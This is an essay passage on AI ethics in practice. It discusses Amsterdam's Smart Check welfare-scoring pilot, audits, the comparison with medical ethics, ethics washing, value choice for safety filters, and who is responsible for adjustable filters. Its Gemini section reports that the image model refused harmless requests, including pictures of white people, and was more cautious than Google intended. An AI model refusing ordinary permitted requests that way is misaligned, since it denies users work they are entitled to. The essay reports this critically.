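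Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* concludes that Amsterdam had followed all the usual advice on responsible AI. But people disputed from the start whether the procedure reflected the right values. The city had consulted its Participation Council, a committee of 15 that includes welfare recipients and their advocates. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed some variables the council had criticised but went ahead with the pilot.

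Defenders of the procedure can fairly reply that it included the pilot, which exposed the bias before Smart Check replaced anyone's judgement. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, raises a harder objection. The city went back to its caseworkers, although its own analysis had found that they too were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. Whether it is right to use a product depends partly on what people would do without it, but Smart Check offered no improvement to justify its cost.

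### The case for procedures

In a company with thousands of engineers, good intentions seldom affect a product unless somebody has to act on them by a certain date. A procedure gives a junior engineer an accepted way to raise a problem and obliges a manager to answer. It also creates a record, so the company does not have to start again when the people who cared most about the problem leave.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) develops this view into a method. It accepts that companies' principles are often vague, but proposes that internal auditors use them as a guide and treat each possible violation as a risk to investigate before release. If a company has promised to avoid unfair bias, for example, the auditors would ask how the product might be unfairly biased, and against whom.

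Some of the best evidence for procedures comes from a critic, Mittelstadt (2019). *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* cites research that combined many studies of behaviour at work. This research found that the mere existence of a code of ethics had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, and that codes made a difference only when organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. The research did not concern AI products, but it suggests that a company with principles and no procedures should expect very little from its principles, and that reviews without authority, like those some ethics staff described earlier, will not achieve much more.

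Even a well-enforced audit can show only that a product meets the company's principles, not that those principles are the right ones.

### What medicine has and AI development lacks

Many lists of AI principles resemble the principles of medical ethics, which have clearly influenced how doctors work. Mittelstadt argues that AI developers should not expect the same success, because medicine has four supports that AI development lacks. The table lists these supports and what has changed since he wrote.

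| Medicine | AI development in 2019 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| A shared aim, the patient's health, and a duty to put patients first | Duties mainly to employers and shareholders | Little change |
| A long history and detailed professional norms | Short, general codes | More specialist jobs and routines |
| Tested ways of turning principles into practice | Methods tried mostly in universities | Many more tools, but little evidence of their effects |
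| Licences, malpractice law and professional boards | Few sanctions | New legal duties and fines for companies |

Suppose a hospital manager tells a doctor to send a sick patient home to free a bed. The doctor can cite her duty to the patient, and she could lose her licence if she obeys. An engineer whose manager tells her to launch a hiring tool that works badly for older applicants is in a weaker position. The applicants are not her clients, and her job doesn't require a licence that she could lose by complying. She might also lose her job if she refuses.

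Mittelstadt also argues that agreement on principles can hide disagreement about what they require. A company therefore cannot justify a particular threshold by pointing out that everybody supports fairness. In Amsterdam, the officials and the welfare recipients both wanted a fair system but disagreed about whether one could score applicants at all.

The comparison makes medicine look a little better than its history warrants. Doctors already had a long ethical tradition when American researchers carried out the Tuskegee syphilis study, and many modern protections exist because of abuses like that one. Mittelstadt acknowledges this history. AI development may simply be at an earlier stage, but that doesn't lessen the harm it does to people in the meantime.

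One of Mittelstadt's remedies is to license developers of high-risk systems, such as face recognition for the police. This would give engineers a professional reason to refuse bad instructions. But large teams build these systems, and he notes that a fault usually can't be traced to one person. Duties on the company, the more common approach in recent laws, therefore seem more promising than licences for individuals. Mittelstadt similarly calls for an ethics of AI businesses, not only of the people who work in them.

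### Ethics washing and ethics bashing

Some critics think the procedures mainly protect the companies. They call this "ethics washing", which means using ethical language and committees to look responsible without changing what the company does. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, describes ethics in such cases as "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint". When this happens, product plans and release dates determine the company's decisions.

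The critics' best argument is that a company can sign a list of principles for almost nothing and improve its reputation at once. This gives lawmakers a reason to wait and see whether self-regulation works, so even sincere, hard-working ethics staff may help to delay a law that would have protected people better. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes the researcher Ben Wagner, who warned that ethics was becoming the "easy" or "soft" option for companies avoiding regulation. The paper welcomes voluntary principles, but says that societies can't leave human rights to non-binding rules.

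Pressure inside a company can produce the same result without any plan to mislead the public. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) draws on research into organisational silence, in which employees under pressure avoid raising ethical problems. A review board will find few problems if the people who know about them keep quiet.

One way to test the accusation is to ask whether a procedure has ever cost the company anything. Google Cloud's committee refused to help a lender score borrowers, giving up work in a market the company expected to be worth billions, so that decision was more than public relations. But Google later removed its list of prohibited uses, which supports the critics. Because the same company can provide evidence for both sides, the charge needs proof in each case. Voluntary ethics also did not prevent the EU, California and New York from passing laws, though nobody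 can know whether those laws would have come sooner without it.

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, argues that some critics make the opposite mistake. They come to identify ethics with company boards and public relations, and then dismiss the whole subject. She describes three misunderstandings behind this "ethics bashing":

- Ethics is a cover for bad behaviour.
- Moral philosophy is an alternative to politics and campaigning, so people must choose between them.
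- Moral philosophy is an academic luxury that contributes little to practical problems.

Bietti sees ethics as inquiry into what people should do, including which laws they should pass. Even someone who calls a review board a sham is making a moral judgement about what the company owes the public. Regulation doesn't remove the need for such judgements either. After a bank lists every harm that its lending tool might cause, as the EU will require, somebody still has to decide whether those harms are acceptable. Bietti's argument defends moral reasoning, but a company can't use it to defend a weak board.

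### Judgement in context

In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) question the idea that a company starts with clear principles and then applies them well or badly. They interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI against human trafficking, including technology developers, researchers, charity workers and police. Almost everyone in this field wants to prevent exploitation, so a lack of commitment cannot easily explain their disagreements.

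The interviewees understood privacy very differently. One worked on a chatbot for people who might be in danger, and assumed that an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder. The chatbot therefore had no accounts, did not record users' internet addresses, and had a button for leaving quickly. Another investigated trafficking online and wanted to combine as much data as possible, believing that exploitation was serious enough to outweigh the privacy of the people in the data. A principle such as "respect privacy" would not have settled the matter, because each had their own view of what protecting people required.

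Do-Ngoc and Carmel found four points at which an ethical concern can get lost:

| What happens to the concern | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|
| Nobody recognises it | An investigator had little to say when asked about racial profiling |
| Something else outweighs it | A specialist in business software said revenue had to come first |
| Nobody can act on it, or they pass it on | A researcher lacked the money and contacts to work with future users |
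| It does not last in the product | Tools fell out of use after staff left |

Do-Ngoc and Carmel conclude that a checklist alone may be too rigid, partly because it can miss what a team decided not to do. One team left photographs out of a tool for workers because images could put the workers at risk. Someone assessing the finished tool might never learn that the team had considered including them. Do-Ngoc and Carmel recommend that developers record the reasons for their decisions and the options they rejected.

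This evidence complicates Mittelstadt's comparison, because these practitioners shared a broad aim and still disagreed about what it required. But the study is small, relies on what people said about their own work, and did not include trafficking survivors. Judgement in context also has a weakness, because the investigator was exercising it too. To say that he or she gave privacy too little weight, one needs a standard that doesn't depend on the investigator's point of view.

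### If ethics cannot be measured

Google Cloud had reached some of the same conclusions in 2020. Frey ruled out an ethics checklist and wrote that the work was "not (easily) measurable", and that whether a product fits the principles is often subjective and depends on culture. She called certifying a product as perfect "an unreachable goal".

Deciding whether a product is ethical overall takes judgement, because no formula can weigh the benefit of giving a patient a synthetic voice against the risk that someone will fake a politician's speech. But many parts of the work can be measured, such as a filter's errors for each group, the number of proposals that reviewers refused, and how long customers waited for a model card. Reviewers can also use a checklist for simple questions, such as whether a company has tested its speech software on people with different accents.

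Frey's statement also limits what Google can claim. If nobody can measure whether a product fits the principles, showing that a committee met proves only that Google followed its procedure. Beyond that, the company can only give its reasons for the decision. Frey thought that Google could earn trust by explaining how it makes decisions, but outsiders see too few of them to check the explanation. She also observed that no decision would ever have everyone's approval, which leaves open who should decide.

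### Whose values do the settings express?

A safety filter reflects someone's judgment about what is ethical. Stranisci and colleagues point out that the 14 risk categories in Llama Guard come from Meta's usage policy. A social media company has good reasons to worry about copyright and privacy, but a women's refuge or a poetry magazine might choose different categories.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that designers should look for a fair way to choose principles that people with different beliefs could accept, rather than look for the one true moral theory and build it into machines. He argues that even if designers found that theory, they could not persuade everyone else of it, and would end up imposing it on people who had reasonable objections. He examines three ways to choose principles fairly.

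One approach is to rely on human rights, which people support for many different religious and philosophical reasons. A right not to suffer violence is a good reason for a filter to block instructions for an attack, but it helps much less in deciding how much gore to allow in a history lesson. Rights to goods such as education and healthcare would offer more guidance, but fewer people agree on them.

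Another approach comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would be in society. Someone setting a harassment filter behind this veil would not know whether she would be a target of abuse or a speaker of a dialect that the filter mistakes for abuse. She would probably reject a filter whose errors fell mostly on one small group, even if its average error rate was low. Gabriel thinks people in this position would also favour safety, human control and perhaps rules that most help the worst off. But in practice, we have to guess what people behind the veil would choose.

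People could also vote, or somebody could add up their preferences. Even a simple vote can fail to produce a winner. Suppose three equal groups of parents are choosing a filter for a school's chatbot, and the third group thinks a medium filter is worst because it gives a false sense of security.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Strict | Medium | Off |
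| Group 2 | Medium | Off | Strict |
| Group 3 | Off | Strict | Medium |

Two of the three groups of parents prefer a strict filter to a medium one, two prefer a medium filter to none, and two prefer no filter to a strict one. Whichever setting the school picks, a majority would rather have another. Gabriel notes that the economist Kenneth Arrow and others proved more general results of this kind. Discussion before the vote might help, because parents in the third group could learn what a medium filter catches.

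None of these methods produces a numerical threshold, but they help rule out bad ways of choosing one, such as letting the company with the most customers decide for everyone.

### Adjustable filters as respect, or as a burden

Letting customers adjust their filters seems to avoid imposing one company's view on all of them, as a single worldwide setting would. A crime writer, a primary school and a suicide helpline need different settings, and they can each choose their own without having to accept the others' values. On this argument, offering adjustable filters is a way to respect people who disagree.

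The case against these procedures is that a developer can use the settings to hand over its responsibilities. *Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026) continues the satire about turning people into food. The company now sells "values as configuration", and its customers can choose between "Dignity-First" and "Family-Friendly" versions. They can express their values in any way except by objecting to the machine. A note explains that the satire targets the idea that a technical setting can make a harmful use acceptable, not all attempts to align AI with human values.

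Several companies can also contribute to a product without any of them taking responsibility for it. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes earlier research in which engineers took responsibility only for the components they controlled. One developer whom Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed said ethics was up to whoever applied the technology. If the customer replies that it only used the standard settings, the result is what *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls a "nobody's fault" environment.

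*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains why the organisation using a system may be unable to manage its risks. A supplier may keep a risk secret for commercial reasons or not know that it exists. Other risks appear only when somebody combines several companies' products. The paper proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. Applied to the publisher's history app, this principle would give roughly the following division:

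| Decision | Who should answer for it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking child sexual abuse material | The developer, under the law | No customer has a good reason to allow it |
| Reducing errors for particular dialects | The developer | It can retrain the filter |
| How much violence a history lesson may show | The publisher, with advice from teachers | They know the pupils and the subject |
| What happens after a wrongful block | The publisher | It controls the app and can hear complaints |

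A developer who offers adjustable filters respects customers when they know enough to choose. Customers need error rates for each setting, preferably by group, and a safe default if they don't choose. Without these, the choice is a burden. Google's current default leaves the adjustable filters off and returns no ratings, so customers have little to learn from.

Even when the customer is well informed, an adjustable filter reflects the values of whoever controls the settings, and these are often not the people it blocks or fails to protect. The publisher, for example, chooses the settings for a filter that pupils have to use.

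### Gemini's Vikings

Some value choices are not controlled by any setting. In early February 2024, Google let its Gemini app generate pictures of people. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users soon found it drew Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and that it appeared to refuse requests for pictures of white people. Within three weeks, Google had paused the generation of all pictures of people.

Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. The company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because its users come from all over the world and a request for someone walking a dog should not always produce the same ethnicity. But the tuning did not account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

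Diversity and accuracy are compatible in most cases, although the affair makes them look opposed. A request for a dog walker leaves the person's appearance open, so showing a range of people is both accurate and inclusive. Requests for "a white veterinarian with a dog" or for German soldiers in 1943 restrict it. Drawing those soldiers as Black did little for diversity, misrepresented a racist regime, and could mislead a child about who its victims were.

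Other requests involve a conflict between accuracy and encouragement. Suppose nine out of ten nurses in a country are women, and a teacher asks for ten pictures of nurses. Including one man would match the facts, while including five would show the boys in the class that they could become nurses too. Both are defensible, and the better choice depends on whether the teacher is preparing a lesson on statistics or on careers. The software could ask her, or she could specify what she wants. If developers build a fixed rule into the model, they make the choice for her without telling her.

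Google's aim of serving everyone well was reasonable. The main problem with the tuning was that its developers applied a good general rule to cases it did not fit, much as Frey had warned. A standard safety filter would probably not have helped, because a picture of a Black Viking contains no hatred, sex or violence. Tests with historical requests would have revealed the problem easily. Sundar Pichai seems to have accepted that the procedures had fallen short. He told staff that the biased responses were "completely unacceptable" and promised better launch processes and more testing, according to Michigan Public (2024).

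### Should anyone build it?

Model cards, review boards and safety filters mostly come in after somebody has decided to make a product. A review board can ask whether the product should exist, as IBM's did with the fever cameras, and Frey says that some reviews at Google ended in a decision not to build. But a review usually results in a list of conditions. Mittelstadt complains that AI ethics leaves the legitimacy of particular uses, and the business interests behind them, largely unquestioned.

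Amsterdam shows why the question should come early. The city estimated that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It had hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection. Most of the savings would have gone to the city, while applicants would have faced delayed payments and visits from investigators when Smart Check made mistakes. If the council's figure of 3% applied to the pilot, only about 48 of the 1,600 applications were fraudulent, and a computer assessed more than 1,500 honest people for signs of error.

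An ordinary bias test compares how often a system wrongs each group. It does not cover whether the benefits go to the people who bear the risk, or what else the money could buy. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, recalled discussing whether the city could have hired more staff to meet people in person. Welfare recipients and their advocates wanted officials to deal with the rising cost of living and the amount of paperwork.

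Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Such a system would also make mistakes and need its own privacy review. But a person it wrongly selected might get an unnecessary letter about benefits, and would not have to prove her honesty to an investigator.
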